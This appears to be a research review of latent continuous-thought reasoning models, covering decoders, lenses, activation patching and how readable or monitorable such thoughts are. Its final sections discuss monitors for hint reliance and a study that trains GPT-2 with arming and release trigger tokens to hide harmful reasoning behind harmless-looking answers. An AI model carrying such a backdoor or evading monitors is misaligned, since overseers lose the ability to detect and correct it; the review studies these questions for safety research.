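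In the Llama version of CODI, readable results were most common at the first, fourth and seventh states. Cywiński and colleagues found them two states apart, rather than three, in their Llama version, so the spacing may depend on the training run as well as the method. Plain Llama solved only 7.7% of the problems, but its states matched an intermediate result 30.7% of the time on average, about as often as CODI's (30.2%). A high match rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline like this.

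### Removing the thoughts

On ProsQA, removing all the thoughts left Coconut's accuracy almost unchanged, at 97.8% instead of 98.0%. CODI and the placeholder model didn't need theirs either, and only the mixed-stage model lost much, falling from 96.0% to 91.8%. With Llama, no model's accuracy changed. The arithmetic results were very different:

| Model | States with a readable result | Accuracy | Accuracy without thoughts |
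|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2, placeholder | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, mixed-stage | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama, Coconut | 72.5% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama, CODI | 30.2% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama, placeholder | 58.2% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama, mixed-stage | 9.0% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

The number of readable results is a poor guide to a model's accuracy. Among the GPT-2 models in the table, the placeholder model has the largest number of readable results but the lowest accuracy. Among the Llama models, the mixed-stage Coconut has the fewest readable results but the highest accuracy.

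The Llama placeholder model never feeds back a hidden state, yet it also lost more accuracy without its thought positions than Coconut did. A large drop after removal is therefore not evidence that the feedback matters, because the drop can come from losing positions where the model computes or from an unfamiliar format.

The GPT-2 mixed-stage model did better without its thoughts, with 184 wrong answers becoming right and 74 right answers becoming wrong. Aswal and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt that a model simply uses or ignores its thoughts. A simpler explanation may be that the model writes a full solution when it has no thoughts. It probably does, because a Coconut model given fewer thoughts should write out the remaining steps, as Hao and colleagues describe, and the mixed-stage model is still trained to do this. Its accuracy without thoughts is 39.1%, close to the 41.9%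 of the GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning. The Llama version's 49.4% is similarly close to 53.3%.

The same explanation would fit the drop on ProsQA. The model trained on written reasoning scored only 79.0% on that task, so a switch from latent to written reasoning could lower accuracy even if the thoughts held nothing useful. Researchers could easily check this by reading what the mixed-stage model writes when it has no thoughts.

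### Tracing the answer to its source

Aswal and colleagues used activation patching to test what the thoughts do when they are present. They ran the model on a problem with a different answer and restored the original problem's states one layer at a time, at the question, at each thought alone, or at all the thoughts together. They then measured how much of the original output this recovered, averaged over the answer's tokens. On ProsQA, the average divergences in the paper's appendix imply that restoring the question recovers about 90% of Coconut's original output, while restoring all the thoughts recovers about 7%. In arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts recovers 69%, compared with 52% for the question and 40% for the best single thought.

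According to the paper's text, CODI's arithmetic is also best recovered from its thoughts, but the appendix figures imply that 48% is recovered from the thoughts and 60% from the question. For Coconut with Llama, only about 20% is recovered from the thoughts, which fits the earlier evidence that the larger Coconut does less of its arithmetic there.

### Finding the directions that matter

A thought in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and the answer may depend on only some of them. To find the important directions, Aswal and colleagues calculate how small changes in each thought would change the loss on the answer:

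$$g_{i,t} = \nabla_{h_{i,t}} \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is thought $t$ on problem $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss. For each thought position, they stack these gradients into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the gradients are largest. They keep the fewest directions that hold 95% of the total squared size. These directions form the columns of a matrix $B_t$, and the researchers multiply the part of the thought that lies along them by a factor $\alpha$:

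$$h'_{i,t} = h_{i,t} + (\alpha - 1)\, B_t B_t^\top h_{i,t}$$

Suppose a thought has two dimensions and three problems give the gradients (3, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1). The squared sizes add up to 25 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. The first dimension accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the total, so it is the only direction kept. If a thought is (2, 5), $\alpha = 0$ changes it to (0, 5) and $\alpha = 10$ changes it to (20, 5).

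As a control, the researchers did the same with an equal number of random directions. These are the arithmetic results at $\alpha = 0$, which removes the component entirely:

| Model | Unchanged | Sensitive directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-2, placeholder | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% |
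| GPT-2, mixed-stage | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama, Coconut | 33.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% |
| Llama, CODI | 44.4% | 11.3% | 44.6% |
| Llama, placeholder | 26.8% | 25.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama, mixed-stage | 51.7% | 50.9% | 51.7% |

For Coconut with GPT-2, this is strong evidence that a limited part of each thought produces most of its effect. The method selects 127 directions on average, which together hold about 37% of the thought's length. The same number of random directions would hold about 41%, yet removing them does almost no damage.

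The mixed-stage GPT-2 model also depends on its continuous thoughts when they are present, even though it performs better without any. This supports the idea that it switches to written reasoning when the thoughts are removed.

The paper's appendix reports that Llama's arithmetic results show no noticeable deviations from GPT-2's, but the method most affected by removing the sensitive directions is different. With GPT-2, removing them lowers Coconut's score by 26 points and CODI's by 6. With Llama, Coconut loses 2 points and CODI loses 33. How much a thought matters therefore depends on the combination of training method and base model.

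### How few directions?

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts is graded and concentrated in few directions. In arithmetic, the number ranges from 7 of Llama's 2,048 dimensions in the placeholder model to about 300 in the two Coconut versions. On ProsQA, it is 12 to 33 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and one or two of Llama's.

The number of sensitive directions on ProsQA may be very small because of the method. When a model is right and confident, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so the few questions it gets wrong dominate the matrix. Coconut with Llama got two of the 500 test questions wrong and had two sensitive directions. The mixed-stage Llama model got one wrong and had one direction. With GPT-2, Coconut got ten wrong and had about 12 directions. If the gradients came from these test questions, the number of directions may mostly reflect the number of errors.

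Removing the sensitive directions on ProsQA had no effect on accuracy in most models and almost none in the others, but amplifying them did change answers. For Coconut with GPT-2, multiplying the component along these directions by 100 changed 34.4% of answers. Doing the same along random directions changed 1.2%, even though that edit was larger. The sensitive component starts at about 2.6% of the thought vector's length, so the edit makes it about 2.6 times as long as the original vector. The random component starts at about 12% and ends up about 12 times as long as that vector.

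With Llama, multiplying Coconut's sensitive component by just 5 changed half of the answers. No factor up to 100 changed any of CODI's.

The researchers see this as evidence that the thoughts have a small influence on ProsQA rather than none. The experiment shows that Coconut's answers are sensitive to certain directions in the thoughts, but at normal strength the thoughts barely affect them.

### Thoughts that barely change

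Aswal and colleagues then asked whether influential thoughts change more from step to step. They predicted each thought from the earlier ones and scored the predictions with $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the prediction}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the average}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a negative score means the prediction is worse than guessing the average. On ProsQA, copying the previous thought scored 0.992 for Coconut and 0.999 for the placeholder model, so their thoughts hardly change after the first. On arithmetic, copying scored −0.66 for Coconut and −0.68 for CODI. A small neural network did better, scoring 0.43 for Coconut and 0.48 for CODI, so the changes have some regular structure.

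The mixed-stage model's thoughts do change on ProsQA, but they look more like a step counter than a search. The step number accounts for 99.1% of their variation, and differences between questions account for only 0.4%.

The researchers also repeated the predictions using only the sensitive part of each thought. Copying the previous thought then worked much less well, and they conclude that even thoughts that look static evolve in the part that matters. This doesn't follow, because the sensitive directions differ from one step to the next. Suppose a thought stays at (1, 1), while the sensitive direction is the first dimension at one step and the second at the next. The sensitive part goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), although the thought hasn't moved. Something like this probably happens in the placeholder model, where copying scores 0.999 on the whole thought but −0.47 on its sensitive part.

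In GPT-2, the sensitive directions were more stable on ProsQA than in arithmetic for most models, which suggested a link between weak influence and stable geometry. The researchers report that this link doesn't hold in Llama. Coconut's arithmetic thoughts in Llama are nearly static, with a copying score of 0.965, yet removing them lowers accuracy by 21 points.

### What a shared pattern rules out

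The shared patterns don't depend on feedback, but the models may still use them. Coconut and the placeholder model could each compute 24 at a thought position and read it from there when they answer. The stored number would then help to explain the answer, even though neither model needed feedback to store it.

Aswal and colleagues don't test this possibility directly. Their sensitive directions show where a thought affects the answer, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown what those directions represent. Cywiński and colleagues changed a stored value in CODI, and the answer sometimes changed to match. Applying the same patch to the placeholder model would show whether its answer also depends on its readable results. Researchers could also check whether the directions that encode a readable number overlap with the sensitive ones.

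The controls also give some evidence that feedback helps. In arithmetic, Coconut with GPT-2 is about 9 points more accurate than the placeholder model, even though fewer of its states contain readable results. Feedback seems to contribute something that the logit lens doesn't detect.

Attention is no more reliable as evidence than decoded words. On ProsQA, plain GPT-2 and the model trained on written reasoning both attended substantially to thought positions that the researchers had added, although neither had learned to use them, while Coconut and CODI attended little to theirs.

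Aswal and colleagues caution that most of their results come from GPT-2 Small, that every latent-reasoning model in their study uses six thoughts, and that their interventions can create states the models never reach on their own. They also trained separate models for graphs and arithmetic, so the difference between the tasks may partly reflect the training. A single model trained on both would allow a fairer comparison.

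## Can continuous thoughts be translated into sentences?

Researchers can train a decoder to write out continuous thoughts as equations or sentences, and on grade-school arithmetic it often recovers the right steps. But a readable translation isn't always faithful, because the decoder may add steps that weren't in the thought or correctly describe a thought that the model barely uses.

### What a list of words leaves out

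Suppose a thought stores the step 12 × 3 = 36, and the logit lens ranks 36, 12 and 3 as the top tokens. The same numbers would fit 36 / 12 = 3 and 36 / 3 = 12, because the list contains no operator and doesn't distinguish operands from results. It also doesn't show whether 36 is a price or a number of eggs. If the tokenizer splits a number such as 1,250 into pieces, the top token can only be one of them.

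The lens computes a single probability distribution over tokens. To write a step $s$ with $m$ tokens, a translator needs $m$ distributions, each of which depends on the thought $z$ and on the tokens already written:

$$p(s \mid z) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid z,\ y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

This makes the translator a language model itself. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search algorithms, backtracking and forward chaining, don't need one because they take the operators from a known solution or try all four. A monitor that only flags suspicious thoughts, as in *Ulterior Motives* (2026), may not need a translation.

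A decoder that is itself a language model may be able to solve the problem on its own instead of translating the thought. To check for this, researchers can give it a thought from a different problem. If it still writes the right solution to the original problem, the solution didn't come from the thought. They can also edit a number in the problem and see whether the translation changes in the right places. Neither check shows that the reasoning model uses the information the decoder reads. To test that, researchers have to put an altered thought into the reasoning model and see whether its answer changes accordingly.

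### One written step per thought

*SIM-CoT* first reports that Coconut's accuracy generally rose as it was trained with up to four thoughts, then fell to 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the thoughts had become nearly identical, and the logit lens showed mostly numbers and almost no operators.

Their remedy is a second language model that acts as a decoder during training. In one GSM8k-Aug problem, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10% received a bonus, and the first step is 600 × 30 / 100 = 180. The reasoning model produces its first thought, $z_1$, and the decoder has to write this equation from $z_1$ alone. The loss adds up the decoder's errors over all $K$ steps:

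$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j} \log p_\phi(y_{k,j} \mid z_k,\ y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,j-1})$$

The error signal passes back through the decoder into the thoughts, so the reasoning model learns to produce thoughts that the decoder can read. The model can answer questions without the decoder, but researchers can keep it to inspect the thoughts.

The decoder isn't given the question, so it can't solve the whole problem by itself, but it could finish a calculation. If the thought held only 600 and 30%, a decoder that can do arithmetic could calculate 180 and include it in the translation.

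Even an accurate translation of a model's thoughts may not explain its answer. Cui and colleagues found that a SIM-CoT model's answers on ProsQA barely depend on its thoughts, so translating those thoughts into readable steps would reveal little about how the model reaches its answers. Chang and colleagues also found that inserting another problem's thoughts hardly changed their models' answers, which weakens their claim that continuous thoughts faithfully represent reasoning steps.

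Training for readability doesn't seem to reduce accuracy compared with other latent methods. Adding the decoder to Coconut with GPT-2 raised accuracy on GSM8k from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model with a written chain of thought. Adding it to CODI with an 8-billion-parameter Llama raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.1%, but a model with a written chain of thought reached 71.7%.

The gain with GPT-2 is uncertain. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, retrained SIM-CoT and got 33.1%, slightly below their figure for Coconut. Their version of CODI scored 24.6%, little more than half the score Shen and colleagues reported, so these methods may be capable of better results than the retrained models achieved.

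### Writing out the whole chain

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, train the decoder first and then teach a model to think in vectors that the decoder can already read. Their model, FLaRe, doesn't feed back one hidden state at a time as Coconut does. It refines a block of eight vectors together:

1. An encoder compresses a written solution, in equations, into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. A decoder learns to restore the equations from those vectors alone.
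2. A 1-billion-parameter Llama learns to produce such vectors from the question. It starts with random noise and usually refines it in 20 steps.
3. The same Llama reads the question and the finished thought, and writes the answer.
4. The decoder, which the researchers have frozen, can also write out the thought as equations. The Llama doesn't use this text.

The refinement method is called flow matching. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar z$ the encoder's vectors for a correct solution, training mixes the two and asks the model for the direction from one to the other:

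$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z, \qquad \text{target} = \bar z - \epsilon$$

In a second stage, the model trains on thoughts it generates for new questions that come with answers but no worked solutions. Training uses only the thoughts that decode to the right answer. The loss on the final answer also adjusts how the model produces thoughts.

The reading test checks whether the decoded text contains all the results in the reference solution, in the right order. FLaRe passed on about half of the GSM8k questions. Coconut and CODI have no decoder, so the test used the top token from the logit lens for them. A model trained without reasoning and given six blank positions passed on only 3.8% of questions, so the reading method alone doesn't account for most of the readable results.

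For their second test, the researchers paired each problem with a twin that differs in one number. In one problem, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years, which is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. The researchers ran the model on the twin and inserted the resulting thought while the model answered the original question. If it answered 19, it had used the inserted thought.

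| Model | Passes reading test | Follows twin's thought | Follows it when it solves both problems unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | – | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Coconut | 19.1% | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| CODI | 38.5% | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 46.0% | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 48.6% | 37.3% | 76.1% |

The last column is the fairest comparison. The written-chain model received correct steps for the twin, while the others received their own thoughts, which were often wrong. When FLaRe gave neither expected answer, it had nearly always also failed the twin on its own.

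The second stage made the thoughts slightly more readable, but the answers followed them less often. In another test, the model received a thought from an unrelated question. Its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 5.9% after the first stage, but only from 59.1% to 21.6% after the second. The extra training therefore improved accuracy but partly weakened the link between thought and answer, which the reading test alone would not have shown.

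Ouali and colleagues also combined the two tests, using the twins whose edited number changes an intermediate result. The twin's values were readable in Coconut's thoughts in 44.7% of these pairs, but its answer followed the twin in only 8.9%, so a reader would often see steps that don't affect its answer. CODI's answer followed the twin in 40.3% of pairs, but the values were also readable in only 16.1%, so a reader would miss much of what influences the answer. In FLaRe, the values were readable in about 81% of pairs, and in about 41% the answer also followed the twin.

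### How much does the decoder add?

FLaRe's equation decoder receives only the thought, so it can't solve the problem from the question. But it has 3 billion parameters, three times as many as the model that does the reasoning. It is also trained to repair mistakes, because it must write the original equations even when 30% of the encoder's input tokens have been replaced with random ones. Clear equations may therefore come from a thought that was vague or partly wrong.

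The decoded equations and the model's answer don't always agree. After the second stage, the equations led to the right answer on 62.6% of questions, while the model answered 59.1% correctly. With only one refinement step, the equations were right on 36.6% and the model on 56.7%, so on at least a fifth of all questions the model was right although the decoded equations led to a wrong answer. In those cases, the model must have used information that the decoder missed or worked out part of the solution from the question.

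The decoder can also write full sentences, but to do so it reads the question as well as the thought. The question supplies names and units that the equations leave out, but it also lets the decoder solve the problem itself. One comparison suggests that it may do so. The answers from a decoder trained to always read the question were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the reasoning model's, while the gap was 7 points for a decoder that reads only the thought. A direct test would be to give the sentence decoder the right question with the wrong thought. If it still wrote a correct solution, its sentences would be poor evidence of what the thought contained.

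Ouali and colleagues report that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of a written chain in a quarter of the time. That figure compares FLaRe's 57.4% accuracy, with two refinement steps, to the 59.3% of an existing written-chain model. Compared with their own written-chain model, which scored 62.5%, FLaRe reaches 92%. FLaRe is only fast if its thoughts aren't decoded into text. Producing a thought in 20 steps and decoding it took 959 milliseconds per question, compared with 267 for a written chain. A developer could save time by decoding only a sample of thoughts, or by waiting to decode them until the model has answered.

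### Writing some tokens and hiding the rest

Hybrid models avoid translation for the part of the reasoning that they write down. VITAL, the model of Zhou and colleagues, has a small gate that decides at each position whether to write a token or feed back the hidden state:

$$u_{t+1} = \begin{cases} e(x_{t+1}) & \text{if the gate chooses to write} \\ h_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For training, VITAL uses a separate model to score the importance of each token in a written solution. It keeps the top fifth of the tokens in every step and replaces each stretch between them with one continuous thought. For the step 600 × 30 / 100 = 180, VITAL might write only 30 and 180. Token Assorted, an earlier hybrid, instead hides the beginning of the solution and writes out the rest.

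VITAL reads its written tokens back as input, so they are part of the computation and can't be artefacts of a decoder. But they are only fragments of the reasoning. VITAL writes a larger share of numbers than an ordinary written chain does, and less punctuation and connecting text, so its output may leave out the same relations as the logit lens. The scoring model learned from GPT-4's judgements about which words matter in a text, and these may not match what VITAL relies on. Researchers could test whether VITAL relies on a written number by changing it, for example from 180 to 200, and checking whether the rest of the solution follows. Zhou and colleagues instead added noise to the hidden states and found that VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut. This suggests that the written tokens help to preserve information, but it doesn't show that a reader can follow the reasoning from them.

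VITAL with GPT-2 averaged 42.4% on four arithmetic tests, between the best fully latent model trained for the paper (38.7%) and a full written chain (45.2%). It used about 9 positions for its reasoning instead of 26. Accuracy generally rose as the model wrote more tokens, but it also depended on which tokens the model wrote. With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy was 65.4% when the model wrote the most important tokens, 64.1% when it wrote random ones, and 62.1% when it wrote the least important ones, about the same as Coconut.

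### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid fitted to Huginn and Ouro. The lens averages the Jacobians from a state to the last layer at the same position and all later positions. The decoded list therefore contains words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary language model, counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

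The result is still a list of single tokens, so what it can express depends on the vocabulary. In the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B, a token that means "what does this mean" appears in the lens when the text is ambiguous. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar concepts, but that the lens can't show them because English needs several tokens to express them.

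Researchers can test a reading from this lens by replacing one word's direction with another's and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. In *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens*, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared while Qwen was finding the least common multiple of 27 and 90. This suggested that the model multiplies the two numbers and divides by their gcd, which gives 2,430 / 9 = 270. When the researchers replaced the direction for a divisor of 9 with the one for 3, the answer changed to 810, which is 2,430 / 3. This is good evidence that the model used the proposed method in this example, but the researchers had to work out the formula themselves. Nanda considers the lens more useful for suggesting such hypotheses than for confirming them.

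The lens doesn't transfer directly to continuous thoughts. A thought in Coconut is a last-layer state that is fed back as the next input. In an ordinary transformer, a last-layer state affects later positions only through the token the model picks, so the average Jacobian is a multiple of the identity matrix and the lens gives the same result as the logit lens. Researchers would have to read the middle layers at each thought position or fit a new lens that includes the feedback. Even then, the words might be hard to recover, because an early thought may be several passes away from any text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lens mainly reads what the model is about to write.

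The J-lens may also work poorly on GPT-2, the base of many continuous-thought models. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared.

### Thoughts built from word directions

*J-CoT* (2026) builds the lens into the reasoning process. It adds several extra positions after the question and, at the end of each reasoning cycle, describes the state at each one as a combination of Jacobian-lens directions. The result, called a J-thought, is a table with a row for each extra position and a column for each token in the vocabulary:

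$$A_t \in \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}^{M \times |\mathcal{V}|}$$

Here $M$ is the number of extra positions and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A row might have 0.7 in the column for "24" and 0.2 in the column for "miles". Each cycle restarts from the same encoding of the question, and only the J-thought differs, so a reader can see everything one cycle passes to the next.

No decoder can add steps to a J-thought, but the table isn't a sentence. The paper cautions that the table is not a decoded rationale and that the order of its columns has no meaning. The model may use the "24" direction for something other than the number 24. Changing one entry and checking whether the answer changes to match would test this.

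### When a translation comes out empty

If a decoder finds no meaning in a continuous thought, the decoder may have failed or the thought may contain none. Before Kshirsagar applied a word-based lens to the chess model's thoughts, he tested it on written chess reasoning and chose the layers where it recovered real content. On the thoughts, the same lens gave mostly incoherent words that hardly changed from board to board. Kshirsagar takes this as evidence about the thoughts rather than the lens. The test shows that the lens can work on written text, but continuous thoughts could store information in a form that ordinary text doesn't use. Replacing all four thoughts with their average didn't change the number of legal moves the model produced, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any translation.

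## Is latent reasoning as readable as written reasoning?

Latent reasoning is less readable than written reasoning. Anyone can read a written chain, but reading a continuous thought requires access to the model, a decoding tool and usually some idea of what to look for. The gap can be smaller for monitoring. In a direct comparison on arithmetic, trained monitors detected small models' reliance on a hint almost as well from continuous thoughts as from written chains. Written chains are also becoming a less complete record of what the most capable models compute.

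### Four ways to measure readability

The most obvious measure of readability is how much of the reasoning a reader can recover. Decoders recover most of the steps from some continuous-thought models on short arithmetic problems, but far fewer on longer ones.

The model may not have used the recovered steps to reach its answer, and whether it did is measured separately. In Ouali and colleagues' twin-problem test, answers followed a written chain of reasoning far more reliably than they followed CODI's latent thoughts.

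Written and latent reasoning also differ in what a person needs to read them. Anyone who knows the language and the subject can read a written chain. Using a lens requires access to the model's hidden states, and using a probe also requires labelled examples of what it is meant to detect.

Finally, a method may stop working on unfamiliar tasks. Most of the decoding results come from one or two datasets, so there is little evidence about how often this happens.

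The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor can succeed without recovering any reasoning steps if other evidence reveals the behaviour.

### A hint test with and without written reasoning

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One answers directly, one writes a chain of thought, and the other two use continuous thoughts from CODI and SIM-CoT. The researchers ran each question twice, once as it stands and once with a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. The monitors had to detect when the suggestion had changed the model's answer:

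$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{with hint}} = y_{\text{hint}} \text{ and } \hat{y}_{\text{without hint}} \neq \hat{y}_{\text{with hint}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each monitor saw only the run with the hint. The suggested answer was always correct, because a wrong one would have made the task too easy. The models rarely give a particular wrong answer without a hint, so a monitor could have just checked whether the answer matched the hint.

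The released CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't exploit the hints in arithmetic. A correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8k from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all four versions on questions with hints and saved copies as the models came to rely on the hints more. By the end, every version answered more than 93% of questions correctly with a hint, while its accuracy without one had hardly changed.

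They tested several kinds of monitor:

- A simple baseline flags every answer that matches the hint.
- Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, reads the question, the hint and the written chain, and judges whether the hint steered the answer. It has no special training.
- A fine-tuned language model learns from labelled examples. It reads the question and the visible output, and in some versions also the words decoded from the continuous thoughts.
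- A probe, also trained on labelled examples, reads the model's hidden states at the answer tokens.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitors were trained on GSM8k and ECQA (commonsense questions), but not on SVAMP (arithmetic) or SIQA (questions about social situations). The paper reports the scores on the two new datasets and the change from the familiar ones. The GSM8k and ECQA columns are calculated from these by subtraction.

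| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written chain | Chain and answer, no training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written chain | Chain and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written chain | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
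| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and logit-lens words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and logit-lens words | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

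The baseline scored between 0.56 and 0.74 on the familiar datasets. On GSM8k, the logit-lens words raised the text monitor's score for both latent models from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for a written chain. SIM-CoT's training is meant to make each thought readable, but its decoder helped much less. On ECQA, the decoder wrote the same empty phrase, beginning with "People", for every thought.

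Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their explanation of the arithmetic result is convincing. In one written chain, the model calculates 20 − 4 = 16 and 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, then answers 60. Across cases where the model relied on the hint, the last written step contradicted the answer 79% of the time, compared with only 4% in other cases.

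Commonsense reasoning leaves fewer contradictions, because a model can find plausible support for almost any option. On ECQA, the chain left out the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others. When the researchers created a mismatch by substituting the chain from another question, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

In arithmetic, the written chain recorded the calculation the model would have followed without the hint. That calculation contradicted the model's answer, which exposed the hint. An unfaithful chain can therefore be a good basis for monitoring even though it does not explain how the model reached its answer.

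### What the monitors may have detected

The best monitors mostly use the answer tokens rather than the continuous thoughts, so their success is not evidence that the thoughts are readable. The highest score in the table, 0.94, is for the model that does no intermediate reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues also tested monitors restricted to the reasoning itself. On GSM8k, reading the text mostly worked better for written chains, while probing worked better for continuous thoughts. On ECQA, probing had a slight advantage, but all the scores were lower.

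Because the hint is always correct, a model counts as relying on it only if it would have got the question wrong without it. A monitor could therefore score well just by estimating how hard the question is for the model. This would explain why a monitor that sees only the question and the answer scores 0.81 to 0.87 on GSM8k. A monitor trained to predict the model's errors on questions without hints would show how much of the score comes from difficulty alone.

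The ECQA averages also cover different ranges of reliance on hints. Before the extra fine-tuning, a hint raised the written-chain model's accuracy from 62.9% to 86.4%, but CODI's only from 66.4% to 67.4%. The written-chain average therefore includes only copies that rely heavily on hints, while CODI's also includes copies that barely use them. The researchers plot the scores against reliance for this reason. The averages alone don't show that CODI is easier to monitor than a written chain on ECQA.

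### The reader's prior knowledge

Qwen3-14B scored 0.88 on GSM8k from the written chain without any examples. The researchers didn't give it the logit-lens words, so they haven't shown how well an untrained reader would do with continuous thoughts. The monitors that did well on the latent models learned from labelled cases of the exact behaviour they had to find, and the probes used more than a thousand per task. The researchers could easily produce these labels by running every question with and without the hint, but nobody can label examples of a kind of misbehaviour they haven't thought of.

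Monitors of latent models also transferred less well to new questions. When moved from ECQA to SIQA, monitors of the two latent models lost 0.14 to 0.25 in score, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for monitors of the written chain. SIM-CoT's probe scored 0.53 on SIQA, barely better than guessing, while CODI's scored 0.74, about the same as the probe on the written-chain model. In arithmetic, nearly all the monitors lost little, but those that read SIM-CoT's decoded thoughts lost about 0.1. Someone relying on these monitors would need to know that the new task resembled the old one.

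The experiment covers one small base model and one induced behaviour. It includes no recurrent-depth models, so it can't show whether monitors would work as well on Huginn or Ouro.

### A model trained to reason towards harm

*Ulterior Motives* tests a more worrying case, in which the reasoning is harmful but the answer looks harmless. For each of 12,000 short stories about social situations, GPT-4o wrote one moral and one immoral line of reasoning, each five steps long. GPT-2 then learned to reason about the stories under Coconut's curriculum.

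Two trigger tokens in the prompt controlled what the model learned. The first "arms" the model by pairing the story with immoral reasoning, and the second releases a harmful answer, but only if the model is armed:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning during training | Moral answers in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | 93.8% |
| Arming and release | Immoral | 12.4% |

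The researcher trained a linear probe on each of six thoughts to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. These two groups lead to different answers. The real test was whether the same probe could tell prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with none, since both of those lead to harmless answers:

| Thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
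| Accuracy on the training pair | 97.2% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on the harmless-looking pair | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| AUROC on the harmless-looking pair | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.724 | 0.651 |

The armed model can be detected much more reliably from its first thought than from its last. The paper describes this as planning followed by suppression. In plots of four example stories, the armed model's thoughts start near those that lead to harmful answers and then move towards those that lead to harmless ones.

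A monitor for rare misbehaviour can tolerate few false alarms, so even an AUROC of 0.951 may be too low. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases would catch about half of the armed cases at the first thought and about 4% at the sixth.

The probe may also have learned to detect the arming trigger rather than harmful reasoning. In both the training pair and the test pair, only one group contains that trigger. A probe that detected only a trace of the token in the first thought would pass the test, and its accuracy would fall as the trace faded over later thoughts. Including the release trigger in both training groups doesn't prevent this. A fair control would add a trigger that has no effect on the model's behaviour and check that the probe doesn't respond to it.

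The paper argues that the harmful answers come from the latent state, because the release trigger alone has no effect. But the model can still attend to both triggers in the prompt when it writes its answer, so it could respond to the combination without using its latent thoughts. On several other tasks, Coconut's answers barely depend on those thoughts. Replacing the armed thoughts with ordinary ones would test whether they matter here, but the study only detects the armed state and doesn't intervene on it.

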